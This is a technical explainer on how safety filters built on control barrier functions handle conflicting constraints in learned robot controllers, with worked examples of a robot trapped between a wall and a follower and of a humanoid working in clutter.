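# Conflicting safety constraints in learned robot controllers

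## Background: holding a learned robot controller to several safety constraints

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to a command such as a velocity, an acceleration or a steering rate. Engineers train it on demonstrations to imitate an expert's commands, or by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the policy tries actions over many practice runs and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. After training, it runs many times a second and each time produces one command, which control engineers write as u.

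A robot with a learned controller usually has to satisfy several safety constraints at once. An arm has to keep its joints within their range and stay clear of the person beside it. A car has to avoid other vehicles, keep to its lane and leave room for cyclists. Most of the time many commands satisfy every constraint, but sometimes none does. The robot moves anyway, so it will violate at least one constraint, and which ones it violates depends on how the designers combined them.

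### Where the constraints come in

A well-trained policy can still issue a dangerous command. Imitation learning minimises average error over recorded examples, and RL maximises average reward over practice runs, so a policy can score well on either measure and still fail badly in a state that training barely covered. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a policy on a real Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 degrees of freedom. The policy broke its limits 10.04 times per second, even though its training had discouraged violations.

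That policy is an example of imposing constraints during training. The usual formulation gives each violation a cost and maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost under a budget. Because the budget limits only the average, a policy that collides once in a thousand runs satisfies a budget of one collision per thousand runs. The method Muraccioli and colleagues used on the H1 is a little different. It randomly ends practice runs early when the policy breaks a limit, so that the policy loses future reward. Both methods train the policy to tend to satisfy the constraints, but neither guarantees that it will in any given state, and changing the constraints means training again.

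Designers can instead put the constraints after the network. A safety filter replaces the policy's command with the nearest command that satisfies the constraints, or leaves it unchanged if it already does. The filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the robot. With a filter of this kind, violations fell to 0.80 per second on the H1 humanoid and to zero on a Kinova Gen3 arm. Muraccioli and colleagues saw no violations on the humanoid in simulation, where the filter's model was almost exact. They suspect that on the hardware the filter's estimate of outside forces lagged behind each footfall.

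The last option is to put the filter inside the network, with its calculation as one of the layers, which can help with training. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), abrupt corrections from an outside filter can disrupt the gradients, the signals used to adjust the network's weights, and differentiable filters ease the problem. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much, if at all, a filter hurts the learned policy's performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports a proof that a policy can learn its task without regard to safety, while a filter protects the robot, and still perform as well in the long run as one trained with the constraints in mind. The proof needs a filter that never lets the robot leave the safe set, but conflicting constraints put that guarantee in doubt.

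A robot's planner can also screen out unsafe tasks before the robot moves. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) treat this screening as a separate layer in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, their survey of robotic manipulation work up to April 2026. They also sort safety claims by the evidence behind them, and find that formal support is weak for long tasks with a lot of physical contact. Conflicts over a single command arise in the lower layers, the policy and the filter, where the mathematics is fairly simple.

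### How a constraint becomes a limit on commands

Let x be the robot's state (its position, speed, joint angles and so on) and x′ the rate at which the state changes. For a large class of robots the command enters linearly:

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the change in the state under a zero command, and g(x) describes how the command affects the state. A safety constraint needs a barrier function b(x) that is at least zero exactly when the constraint holds. For "stay out of the wall", b can be the distance to the wall.

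Requiring b ≥ 0 is too late as a rule for choosing commands, since by the time b reaches zero the robot may be moving fast. The barrier condition acts earlier, by limiting how quickly b may fall:

b′ ≥ −κb

The designer picks the gain κ, a positive number. The condition lets b drop quickly when it is large, far from danger, but not at all when b = 0. As long as the robot obeys the condition, b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−κt), so b stays at or above zero if it starts there.

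To see what this means for the command, apply the chain rule. The rate b′ is ∇b(x)·f(x) + ∇b(x)·g(x)u, where ∇b is the gradient of b. Substituting this and moving everything without a u to the right gives

A(x)u ≥ c(x), with A(x) = ∇b(x)·g(x) and c(x) = −κb(x) − ∇b(x)·f(x)

At any moment the state is fixed, so A and c are just numbers, however complicated f, g and b may be. If the command has two components, say forward acceleration and steering rate, the commands that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a straight line in the plane of possible commands. Such a region is called a half-space, whatever the number of components. Each safety constraint gives one half-space, which shifts and turns as the robot moves.

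*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out a guarantee that applies only when every state offers at least one command that meets the condition and the gradient of b does not vanish on the boundary of the safe region. Any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks such a command then keeps the robot in the safe region permanently. It also pulls the robot back if noise pushes it slightly out.

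Take a robot on a straight track, driving towards a wall at distance d, with its velocity as the command. Then b = d, and b′ = −u because driving forward at speed u shrinks the distance at that rate. The barrier condition becomes −u ≥ −κd, or

u ≤ κd

With κ = 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away, and zero when it touches the wall. A larger κ lets it slow down later.

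Most real robots command acceleration or torque, and then b′ does not contain u at all. Engineers get round this by applying the condition twice, first to b and then to the quantity b′ + κb. For the same robot, now with speed v and acceleration u, the result is

u ≤ κ²d − 2κv

This is still a half-space. If κ = 1 and the robot is 2 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second, the limit is −1, so the robot has to brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder.

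### The filter, and what happens when no command is left

A safety filter looks for the command closest to what the policy wanted, among those the constraints allow. With u_policy for the policy's command and one inequality per constraint, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to A_j(x)u ≥ c_j(x) for every constraint j, and u within the actuator limits

This is a quadratic program (QP), a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. Computers can solve small QPs quickly enough for every control step. The velocity-controlled robot at the wall needs no solver, because the filter passes on the smaller of the policy's velocity and κd.

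The feasible set is the set of commands that satisfy every inequality in the program at the current state. Geometrically, it is the overlap of all the half-spaces with the range of commands that the motors, brakes or steering can deliver. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call constraints compatible at a state if at least one command satisfies them all. They also point out that most of the theory deals with a single barrier function, although real machines nearly always need several. The combined program can have no solution even when each constraint alone leaves plenty of commands, as *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes for a constraint on the state paired with one on the input.

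Even a single constraint can leave no feasible command if the actuators are weak. Suppose the brakes of the robot above manage only 0.8 metres per second squared. The barrier condition requires at least 1, so the feasible set is empty. Yet the robot can still stop in time, because full braking from 1.5 metres per second takes about 1.4 metres and it has 2 metres available. With brakes of 0.5 metres per second squared, it would need 2.25 metres and would hit the wall under any controller. An empty feasible set can therefore mean either that the robot cannot stay safe or that the barrier function is badly chosen, and the solver fails in the same way in both cases. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026), which studies a robot with bounded acceleration between two walls, advises checking whether the actuators can keep the robot inside the safe set before adjusting b or κ.

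For a single constraint, Ames and colleagues build the barrier function b from an emergency manoeuvre. They define b as the smallest distance the robot would reach if it started braking hard now. Under mild conditions, hard braking is then allowed whenever b ≥ 0, so the filter always has an allowed command. This method is less reliable with two constraints, because the manoeuvre that protects one may violate the other.

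*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) observes that widening the range of commands, as stronger actuators would, enlarges the set of states where its program has a solution. Some conflicts remain even with no limit on the command, such as when two constraints allow half-spaces of commands that do not overlap.

A better policy also cannot make the filter find a safe command in a state where none exists. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in passing, in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, that whether the program has a solution depends on the constraints and the actuator limits, not on the desired command or how the filter measures closeness. This also holds when the QP is inside the network, because the half-spaces are the same. Better training can still keep the robot away from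 such states.

When the set is empty, the solver returns no command, so a fallback has to supply one. In the two-wall example, the fallback is maximum braking. Muraccioli and colleagues also rely on fallback mechanisms, and they say their formal guarantee no longer applies at that point.

Another common approach is to add a slack variable δ ≥ 0, which loosens a constraint to A(x)u ≥ c(x) − δ, and to discourage its use with a penalty such as pδ² in the cost. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) loosened only the performance goal. Their simulated car could fall short of its cruising speed, but the safe following distance remained a hard constraint. This is sensible when speed conflicts with safety. When two safety constraints conflict, a safety constraint has to be loosened. The program then always has a solution,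 but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that the solution is not guaranteed to be safe.

### Ranked, level and unranked constraints

If a controller cannot satisfy all its safety constraints at once, it would be good to know in advance which to relax first. This requires ranking the constraints, and mathematicians distinguish several kinds of ranking.

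A self-driving car coming up behind a cyclist on a narrow road might have three safety constraints: avoid collisions, stay in its lane, and leave a comfortable gap when passing (passing clearance). Its designers agree that collision avoidance comes first, but they have never settled whether lane keeping matters more than passing clearance.

What they have is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Rankings still have to chain together (if one constraint is above a second and the second above a third, the first is above the third), and they cannot run in a circle. Lane keeping and passing clearance are incomparable: neither is above the other, and they are not level either. A total order is stricter, and places every constraint above or below every other. There are exactly two total orders that respect what the designers did agree on:

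- collision avoidance, then lane keeping, then passing clearance
- collision avoidance, then passing clearance, then lane keeping

A linear extension of a partial order is a total order that agrees with every ranking the partial order contains. The number of linear extensions grows quickly as the partial order leaves more constraints unranked. Three constraints with no ranking among them have six linear extensions, and five have 120. A designer who programs one of these total orders adds rankings to the specification, even if unintentionally. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) avoids committing to a single total order by building the partial order itself into a neural controller.

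A preorder also allows unranked pairs, and it lets two different constraints have equal rank. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives driving examples of each relation. Avoiding a collision ranks strictly above using the turn signals correctly. Staying within the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable.

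"Equally important" and "not ranked" have different consequences, though people tend to confuse them in everyday speech. Two constraints have equal rank when someone has compared them and found them level. Suppose the designers make that judgement about lane keeping and passing clearance, and decide to trade them centimetre for centimetre. Crossing the lane line by 30 centimetres is then exactly as bad as passing the cyclist 30 centimetres too close, so if the car can cross by only 25, crossing is the better option. If the two constraints are unranked, the designers have no rate for trading one against the other. They cannot say which option is better, even if one of the violations is reduced by 5 centimetres.

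Whether two constraints are level or unranked also affects how they compare with other constraints. If designers place ride comfort below lane keeping, and lane keeping is level with passing clearance, then comfort must also be below passing clearance. If lane keeping and passing clearance are unranked, the designers still have to decide how comfort compares with passing clearance.

Wongpiromsarn matches these relations to familiar methods. Lexicographic methods, which settle the first-ranked criterion before considering the second, correspond to a total order, and weighted sums correspond to equal rank. Uniform enforcement imposes all constraints together without ranking them. The lack of a ranking does no harm as long as the feasible set contains a command. When the set is empty and the program falls back on penalised slack, the penalties determine how much violation of one constraint is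 accepted to reduce violation of another, even for pairs that nobody ever compared.

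## A robot between a wall and a follower: how the set of safe commands becomes empty

A robot drives along a straight track, and its command u is its forward speed in metres per second. The robot is 0.8 metres from the start of the track, and a wall stands at 1.0 metre. A second vehicle follows from behind, at 0.5 metres, moving at a steady 1.5 metres per second. The robot must not touch the wall or the vehicle. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat both machines as points and set the gain κ to 1 per second for both constraints.

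For the wall, b is the gap ahead, 0.2 metres. As for the velocity-controlled robot in the background section, the barrier condition is u ≤ κb, which here means

u ≤ 0.2

For the follower, b is the gap behind, 0.3 metres. It changes at rate u − 1.5, because the robot pulls away at u while the follower closes at 1.5. The condition is u − 1.5 ≥ −0.3, or

u ≥ 1.2

The robot can satisfy either condition alone, the first by moving at 0.1 and the second by moving at 1.3. But no speed is both at most 0.2 and at least 1.2, so the feasible set is empty and a filter that enforces both conditions has no command to return.

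### Why two walls never conflict

If a second wall at 0.5 metres replaces the follower, the gap behind the robot changes at rate u, so the condition becomes u ≥ −0.3. Any speed between −0.3 and 0.2, including zero, then satisfies both conditions.

This works wherever the robot is in the corridor. Write p for the position of the wall ahead, q for the wall behind and x for the robot. The two conditions are

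−κ(x − q) ≤ u ≤ κ(p − x)

The upper limit exceeds the lower one by κ(p − q), which is κ times the width of the corridor and therefore always positive.

If the thing at q moves forward at speed v, the lower limit rises by v. The conditions are then compatible exactly when

v ≤ κ(p − q)

The condition depends only on the follower's speed and its distance from the wall, not on the robot's own position. Here 1.5 is far more than 0.5, so the condition fails. A follower with its own safety filter for the same wall would obey this same barrier condition, and the robot between them would then always have a safe command.

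Raising κ only delays the conflict. With κ = 3 the limits leave one safe command, 0.6 metres per second. The follower keeps approaching, so a moment later κ = 3 is too small, and no finite κ is large enough to last until the follower reaches the wall. For linear systems with linear safety limits, Mousavi and colleagues determine whether a higher gain can help by checking the corners of the region the filter is supposed to protect. At some corners the gain multiplies zero, as it would if the robot were touching the wall and the follower at once. If the constraints conflict at such a corner, no gain removes the conflict. Otherwise, when all constraints share one final gain, a formula gives the smallest value that works.

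### A test for any number of constraints

With one command component, it is enough to compare the highest lower limit with the lowest upper limit. Cohen and colleagues state a test that works for any number of constraints and components. Write each condition as c_i + d_i·u ≥ 0, where c_i is a number and d_i is a vector with one entry per component of the command. The constraints are compatible at a state exactly when this holds:

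for all weights λ_i ≥ 0 with Σλ_i d_i = 0, Σλ_i c_i ≥ 0

If some command satisfies every condition, it also satisfies any sum of them with nonnegative weights. When the weights make the d terms cancel, only Σλ_i c_i is left, so that number cannot be negative. Conversely, if no command satisfies every condition, some choice of nonnegative weights cancels the d terms and makes Σλ_i c_i negative. This is Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities.

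In the example, the wall condition is 0.2 − u ≥ 0, so c = 0.2 and d = −1. The follower condition is −1.2 + u ≥ 0, so c = −1.2 and d = 1. With weights (1, 1), the d terms cancel and the c terms add up to 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0. Because this sum is negative, no speed u satisfies both constraints. Its magnitude, 1.0, is the distance between the maximum speed the wall condition allows (0.2) and the minimum speed the follower condition requires (1.2).

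The test is more useful when the command has several components. With no actuator limits, two constraints on a two-component command can conflict only if their d vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Three constraints can conflict even if every pair is compatible. For example, any two of u₁ ≥ 1, u₂ ≥ 1 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 can be satisfied together, but all three cannot. A designer who checked the constraints in pairs would miss this conflict, but the test detects it with weights (1, 1, 1), which give −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The weights also help with diagnosis, because a constraint with weight zero is not part of the conflict those weights reveal.

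### Three causes of an empty set

Suppose the robot can move at most 1 metre per second in either direction, so |u| ≤ 1. Mousavi and colleagues include actuator limits in the same test as the safety constraints. The upper limit is 1 − u ≥ 0. Adding this limit to the follower condition, each with weight 1, gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the robot cannot meet the follower condition even without the wall.

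The wall and follower constraints conflict with each other, and no motor could satisfy both. The follower constraint also conflicts with the actuator limits, but if the wall were not there, a motor that reached 1.2 metres per second would resolve that conflict. Running the test with and without the actuator limits distinguishes the two conflicts.

A third cause is an earlier choice that trapped the robot. When the follower was 2.5 metres from the wall, the compatibility condition held, since 1.5 ≤ 2.5, and many commands were still feasible. But a collision was already certain unless the follower stopped or the robot left the track. The feasible set became empty only when the follower was 1.5 metres from the wall, one second before reaching it. If the track had a siding further back, the robot needed to take it before then, but nothing in the filter would have made it do so.

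Control theorists describe this with viability domains, which are sets of safe states that the robot can stay inside forever, given the right commands. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives an example that combines all three causes. A robot moves in a plane. Its command is its acceleration, and each of the two components must stay between −1 and 1. The robot is heading at speed 1 directly for a corner where two straight walls meet.

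With either wall alone, the robot has a safe command: brake fully and accelerate fully sideways, away from that wall. With both walls, it would have to accelerate sideways in opposite directions at once, and braking alone is not enough. Stronger brakes would make the constraints compatible, so the conflict depends on both the second wall and the actuator limits. By this point it is also too late to recover. In one of the corner shapes Breeden and Panagou consider, the corner is about 0.29 metres away (taking their units as metres and seconds), but stopping from 1 metre per second takes 0.5 metres. The robot should have slowed down earlier, but neither barrier function required it to, because each was designed for a single wall.

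### What slack does with the conflict

A filter with slack always returns a command. Set the motor limit aside again, and let δ_w be the slack on the wall condition and δ_f the slack on the follower condition:

u ≤ 0.2 + δ_w and u ≥ 1.2 − δ_f

The filter minimises p_w δ_w² + p_f δ_f², plus a term for the distance from the policy's command. Designers usually make the penalties large, so that last term hardly matters and can be dropped. Between 0.2 and 1.2 the cheapest slacks are δ_w = u − 0.2 and δ_f = 1.2 − u. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives

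u = (0.2p_w + 1.2p_f) / (p_w + p_f)

This is a weighted average of the two limits. Equal weights give u = 0.7, which violates both conditions by 0.5. A weight of 9 on the follower and 1 on the wall gives u = 1.1, which violates the follower condition by 0.1 and the wall condition by 0.9. Ranking the constraints instead would give u = 0.2 if the wall came first and u = 1.2 if the follower did.

The robot can violate a barrier condition before it collides with anything. If it holds speed u, it reaches the wall after 0.2/u seconds, and the follower catches it after 0.3/(1.5 − u) seconds.

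| Speed held (metres per second) | How the filter arrives at it | Time to the wall | Time until the follower catches up | First contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | wall condition kept in full | 1.00 s | 0.23 s | follower, 0.23 s |
| 0.7 | slack, equal weights | 0.29 s | 0.38 s | wall, 0.29 s |
| 1.1 | slack, 9 to 1 for the follower | 0.18 s | 0.75 s | wall, 0.18 s |
| 1.2 | follower condition kept in full | 0.17 s | 1.00 s | wall, 0.17 s |

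A real filter recalculates its command at every step, but in this example that moves the first contact by less than 5 milliseconds.

The compromise delays the first contact longest, by about 0.05 seconds compared with satisfying the wall condition and by more compared with satisfying the follower condition. That could matter, because if the follower and the robot both stopped instantly after a quarter of a second, 0.7 is the only speed in the table that would have avoided contact. Here, at least, spreading the violation over both constraints is sensible.

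Equal weights came close to the speed that delays contact longest, but this was partly luck. That speed is 0.6, at which the robot meets the wall and the follower at the same moment, after 0.33 seconds. The slack calculation doesn't include time to contact. It adds the squared breaches of two rate limits, so the result depends on how the designer wrote those limits. If the designer measures the wall gap in centimetres and the follower gap in metres, the same breach of the wall condition becomes 100 times larger as a number and 10,000 times larger when squared. "Equal" weights then give a speed of almost exactly 0.2. At that speed the robot meets the follower first instead of the wall, so the choice of units has unintentionally changed which contact comes first.

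The chosen speed also depends on the form of the penalty. If the filter penalises δ instead of δ², every speed from 0.2 to 1.2 has the same total penalty under equal weights. With unequal weights, the filter fully satisfies the constraint with the larger weight and violates the other as much as necessary, much as it would if the constraints were ranked.

Time to first contact also doesn't measure harm. At 0.2 metres per second, the follower hits the robot at a relative speed of 1.3 metres per second. At 0.7, the robot hits the wall at full commanded speed, and the follower reaches it shortly afterwards. Which is worse depends on whether the follower is a padded cart or a forklift, and on what the robot is carrying. Slack weights can reflect that judgement, but only if somebody has made it and expressed it in units of barrier breach.

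Breeden and Panagou use a more cautious kind of slack. Their filter can loosen the condition only by multiplying the gain κ by a factor of at least 1, with a penalty for doing so. Far from a boundary, this allows more commands. At the boundary, b is zero, so the constraint is as strict as before. For the robot on the track, a factor of 3 on both constraints leaves 0.6 as the only allowed command. The factor needed grows without limit as the follower approaches the wall. The method does not allow one collision to prevent another, but it can still leave no allowed command when the robot is trapped.

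### What designers can guarantee beforehand

Ideally, we would know before the robot moves that the feasible set will never be empty. Testing one state is quick, but a guarantee has to cover every state the robot might reach. Researchers have found several ways to guarantee this, which differ in their assumptions and in how much computation they need.

The simplest guarantee extends the argument about two walls. Suppose a robot has as many quantities to limit as its command has components, and each quantity must stay between fixed lower and upper limits. Cohen and colleagues call these limits box constraints on the outputs. They also require a vector relative degree, which roughly means that the robot can control each quantity independently. More precisely, the designer differentiates each quantity until the command appears, and the matrix that maps the command to those derivatives must be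 invertible.

Under these assumptions the constraints are always compatible. Because the quantities are independent, the d terms in the test cancel only when the two limits on each quantity get equal weight. The c terms then add up to a positive multiple of the distance between the limits, as in the corridor. The designer only has to check that the matrix is invertible. With a suitable measure of closeness to the policy's command, the filter also becomes an explicit formula that needs no solver. Cohen and colleagues note that aerospace requirements often prohibit running an optimiser inside the control loop.

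Cohen and colleagues tried this in simulation on a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has two commands, total thrust and turning moment. They limited its height and its tilt. The two limits are independent as long as the tilt stays below 90 degrees, because at 90 degrees thrust no longer affects height. The nominal controller aimed for points outside the limits, but the drone stayed inside them. Limiting height and tilt uses both commands, which leaves none for limiting horizontal position. In a second simulation, they limited height and horizontal position in a simplified model without tilt, and had another controller make the drone follow that model. This version is safe only if the drone follows the model closely enough.

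The theorem covers neither actuator limits nor the follower, whose position is a moving limit. Mousavi and colleagues can include actuator limits, and they also allow the number of limited quantities to exceed the number of command components. For each direction in the space of commands, they compare the tightest lower limit with the tightest upper limit, as 1.2 and 0.2 are compared above. A linear program, solved once before deployment, then certifies a whole region of states. However, they assume linear dynamics and linear safety limits, and the limits from the actuators must align suitably with those from the constraints.

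In one example from Mousavi and colleagues, changing the gain was not enough. A mass on a line can accelerate at up to 2 in either direction, and one constraint requires position plus velocity to stay above −1. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, that constraint alone requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, which exceeds the limit. Mousavi and colleagues made two of the position constraints act earlier, which excluded such states from the protected region. They then calculated that a common final gain of 7/19 or more would keep the filter feasible throughout the remaining region. The guarantee therefore covers fewer starting states than the original design was supposed to protect.

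They also simulated an aircraft with two commands, for the aileron and the rudder, and limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. A filter for roll rate and sideslip kept both within their limits but let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter for all three held the load to 0.00771 g. The proof does not strictly apply here because the simulated aircraft was nonlinear.

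Breeden and Panagou keep the actuator limits and allow nonlinear dynamics. In their method, the designer builds each barrier function separately but assumes that the actuators are weaker than they are. In the corner example, both acceleration components can reach 1, but the designer assumes that their absolute values add up to at most about 0.83. Each barrier function then makes the robot slow down earlier, and the unused strength is available when two constraints apply at once.

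This guarantees a common command only if no two constraints pull in opposing directions, meaning that the dot product of any two d vectors is zero or more. Two walls that meet at a right angle or wider meet this condition. A sharper corner does not, and neither do the wall and the follower, whose d values are −1 and 1. For such cases, Breeden and Panagou search for states where two or more barrier functions are at zero and no command works. They add a new barrier function to exclude a cluster of those states, and repeat until none are left or the protected region is empty. For a sharp corner, one extra flat wall across the tip was enough. For a rotating body whose instrument had to avoid pointing in two directions, the search added two barrier functions. They acknowledge that the final region is generally smaller than it needs to be, and that a poor choice of clusters can make the number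 of added functions grow very rapidly.

Designers who already have their barrier functions can check the states directly. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, cover the safe region with small cubes. At the centre of each cube, they find the command that satisfies all the conditions by the largest margin. They use that margin and a bound on how fast the conditions change with the state to calculate how far from the centre the same command still works. If that distance doesn't cover the cube, they divide the uncovered part into smaller cubes and check those. A negative margin at any centre proves that no command satisfies all the conditions there.

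This procedure gives an exact answer when it finishes, and it is certain to finish if the actuators are bounded and the constraints are compatible with some margin everywhere. Tan and Dimarogonas tested it on a system with two state variables that had to stay in a ring between two ellipses. With both command components limited to 3, a laptop took 169 seconds to confirm compatibility. With a limit of 2, it found a counterexample in 23 seconds, at a state just inside the outer ellipse. Putting the numbers into the conditions shows that the outer constraint fails there by itself, so the actuator limit caused the failure, not a conflict between the two ellipses. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method is infeasible for a system like a humanoid.

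Checking only a few states and filling in the rest takes much less computation than checking them all, but it is not safe in general. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2025) shows this with a state that ranges from 0 to 3. Safe commands exist at both ends, but none exists at 1.5, where one condition requires u ≤ 1.36 and the other u ≥ 1.5. The paper also gives certificates for when the shortcut is valid, all of which assume that the conditions curve in a favourable direction between the sampled states (concavity, in most cases). One certificate requires a single command that works at every corner of a region, which then works everywhere inside it. Another uses a different command for each corner and blends them for the states in between. If the command affects the constraints in the same way at every state, as in a linear system with linear limits, the blend needs no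 further check.

These certificates need only interval comparisons or linear programs, solved once in advance. For three heated rooms that had to stay between 25 and 30 degrees, solving one linear program showed that holding every heater valve at 0.78 satisfied all six limits throughout the region. The certificates can prove that constraints are compatible, but if all of them fail, the constraints may still be compatible.

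Sometimes a designer can avoid enforcing several barrier functions at once. In *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, Jiang and Clark (2026) describe an irregular safe region as a union of simpler regions, each with its own barrier function. The robot only has to stay in one of them, so the filter enforces one condition at a time and switches when the current one leaves too few commands. They verify the switching in advance for systems with polynomial dynamics. This method suits a robot moving through connected rooms, but it doesn't help the robot between the wall and the follower, because that robot has to avoid both at once.

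To guarantee that robot's safety, the designer has to include the follower's position and speed in the state and assume something about how the follower will drive. If the follower always slows down enough to satisfy v ≤ κ(p − q), the two constraints never conflict, provided the robot's motor is fast enough. If the follower may arrive at 1.5 metres per second whatever is in front of it, no certificate can cover the states in which the robot is already trapped.

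## A humanoid with many collision constraints enforced at once

A humanoid in a cluttered room can have several hundred constraints and around twenty command components, compared with two constraints and one command component for the robot between the wall and the follower. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) represents the body of the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, as 19 spheres. Every sphere has to stay clear of every obstacle, so ten obstacles produce 190 constraints. Another 29 constraints stop parts of the body, such as a hand and the torso, from hitting each other. With 50 obstacles, the total reaches 979.

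Simpler descriptions of the robot don't work well in clutter. If one cylinder represents the whole body, the robot can't reach into a cupboard, because the cylinder won't fit. Constraining only the body part closest to an obstacle works in open space, but among several obstacles, moving that part away can push another part into something else. For example, turning the shoulder also moves the elbow, forearm and hand.

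Checking compatibility in advance is also unrealistic for a problem this large. Chen and colleagues note that Breeden and Panagou's method took over 1,000 seconds on a four-dimensional problem with two constraints. They accept that the feasible set will sometimes be empty and look for the least bad command when it is.

### Why the constraints conflict

Chen and colleagues use a slightly different rule from the barrier condition. A constraint has no effect until two bodies come within a safety margin of each other. Within that margin, the gap between them has to grow at or above a minimum speed. In their simulations, the margin is 5 centimetres for obstacles and 1 centimetre between body parts, and the minimum speed is 0.5 metres per second.

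Sometimes the constraints conflict because the robot is trapped, for instance when an obstacle moves towards its base and other obstacles block its way out. In other cases a safe command exists but the constraints exclude it. Suppose the hand is between two shelf boards, 2 centimetres from each. The lower board's constraint requires the hand to rise at 0.5 metres per second, and the upper board's requires it to descend at the same speed. No command can satisfy both constraints, even though the hand could safely slide out horizontally.

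The arm's geometry can also cause a conflict. A hand's top speed depends on how far its arm is extended, so a retreat speed that one hand can manage may be impossible for the other. Setting a low retreat speed for both would avoid this, but the robot would then react too weakly to obstacles.

### Relax first, then follow the policy

Chen and colleagues start with an ordinary slack method, the Relaxed Safe Set Algorithm (r-SSA). It gives each constraint j a slack δ_j and solves one problem:

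minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² + (q/2)Σδ_j² subject to A_j(x)u ≥ c_j(x) − δ_j, δ_j ≥ 0, and u within the actuator limits

The weight q sets how much safety matters relative to following the policy. If q is too small, the robot stays close to the policy's command even when this causes large constraint violations.

Their main method, the Projected Safe Set Algorithm (p-SSA), splits this into two problems. Phase one ignores the policy and finds the smallest relaxation that leaves at least one command:

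minimise Σδ_j² subject to the same constraints

Phase two fixes the slacks at the values found, δ_j*, and picks the nearest command to the policy's:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to A_j(x)u ≥ c_j(x) − δ_j*, and u within the actuator limits

Phase two always has a solution, because phase one has found a command that meets the relaxed constraints. If the original constraints are compatible, all the slacks are zero and p-SSA acts as an ordinary safety filter.

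For the robot on the track, the wall condition was u ≤ 0.2 and the follower condition was u ≥ 1.2. If the policy outputs 2 metres per second, r-SSA with q = 1 commands 1.4, which exceeds the wall limit by 1.2. With q = 10 it commands about 0.82. p-SSA commands 0.7 regardless of the policy's output, because phase one allows no other speed. Phase one usually leaves a humanoid more freedom. In the shelf example, it stops the hand moving up or down but doesn't restrict horizontal motion, so phase two lets the policy slide the hand out. If the policy's output doesn't include that motion, p-SSA leaves the hand where it is.

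Phase one still has to divide the violation among the constraints. Chen and colleagues weight every constraint equally and leave better choices to future work. They suggest that a constraint could count for more if it protects against a high-torque link or is closer to being violated. All their constraints concern distances, so they avoid mixed units. But the result of equal weighting depends on how the designer models the scene. If two identical constraints describe the wall on the track, its violation counts twice, and the speed drops from 0.7 to about 0.53.

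Squaring the slacks also affects how many constraints are violated. In *ElastiQP*, Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026) took control problems for a humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom and tightened one constraint until no solution was left. Their solver, which penalises the sum of the violations, violated one constraint, while two solvers that penalise the squares violated 28 and 29. The researchers constructed these conflicts, so the test doesn't measure how often conflicts occur. Spreading the violation over many constraints is not always worse, because many small intrusions into a 5-centimetre margin may cause no contact, while one large intrusion could be a collision.

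### Tests in clutter

The simulations used two versions of the G1. One had a fixed base and 17 degrees of freedom, seven for each arm and three for the waist. The other had a mobile base, which added three more. The robot had to bring its wrists, and its base if mobile, to a series of target positions among spheres with a 5-centimetre radius. The fixed robot faced 5 or 10 spheres and the mobile one 10 or 50, and the spheres either stayed still or drifted at random, which made eight tasks. A conventional feedback controller supplied the desired commands without accounting for safety.

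Chen and colleagues ran p-SSA, r-SSA with a weight of 10, and a plain filter for 2,000 steps on each task. When the plain filter found no solution, it passed the desired command through unchanged. Infeasible steps were more common with more obstacles, with moving obstacles and with a fixed base.

A low rate of infeasible steps doesn't mean that a controller is safe. The plain filter often had fewer infeasible steps than the other two methods because the simulated obstacles weren't solid, so the robot could swing an arm through them into empty space, where few constraints applied. With p-SSA and r-SSA, the robot stayed close to the obstacles without hitting them, and so kept facing conflicting constraints.

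Both slack methods violated the constraints far less than the plain filter, and p-SSA violated them less than r-SSA. One of the scores measures total slack during infeasible steps, which is close to what phase one minimises, so p-SSA had an advantage there. p-SSA also intruded less into the safety margins, which is more independent evidence. In many tasks r-SSA tracked the targets better but had larger violations.

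Chen and colleagues reran r-SSA with weights from 1 to 900,000 to see whether tuning would close the gap. With careful tuning, r-SSA could match p-SSA, but the trade-off between tracking and safety differed from task to task. In some tasks, raising the weight past a certain point worsened tracking without making the robot any safer. p-SSA balanced the two well in all eight tasks without this tuning, though its designers still had to choose margins, retreat speeds and constraint weights.

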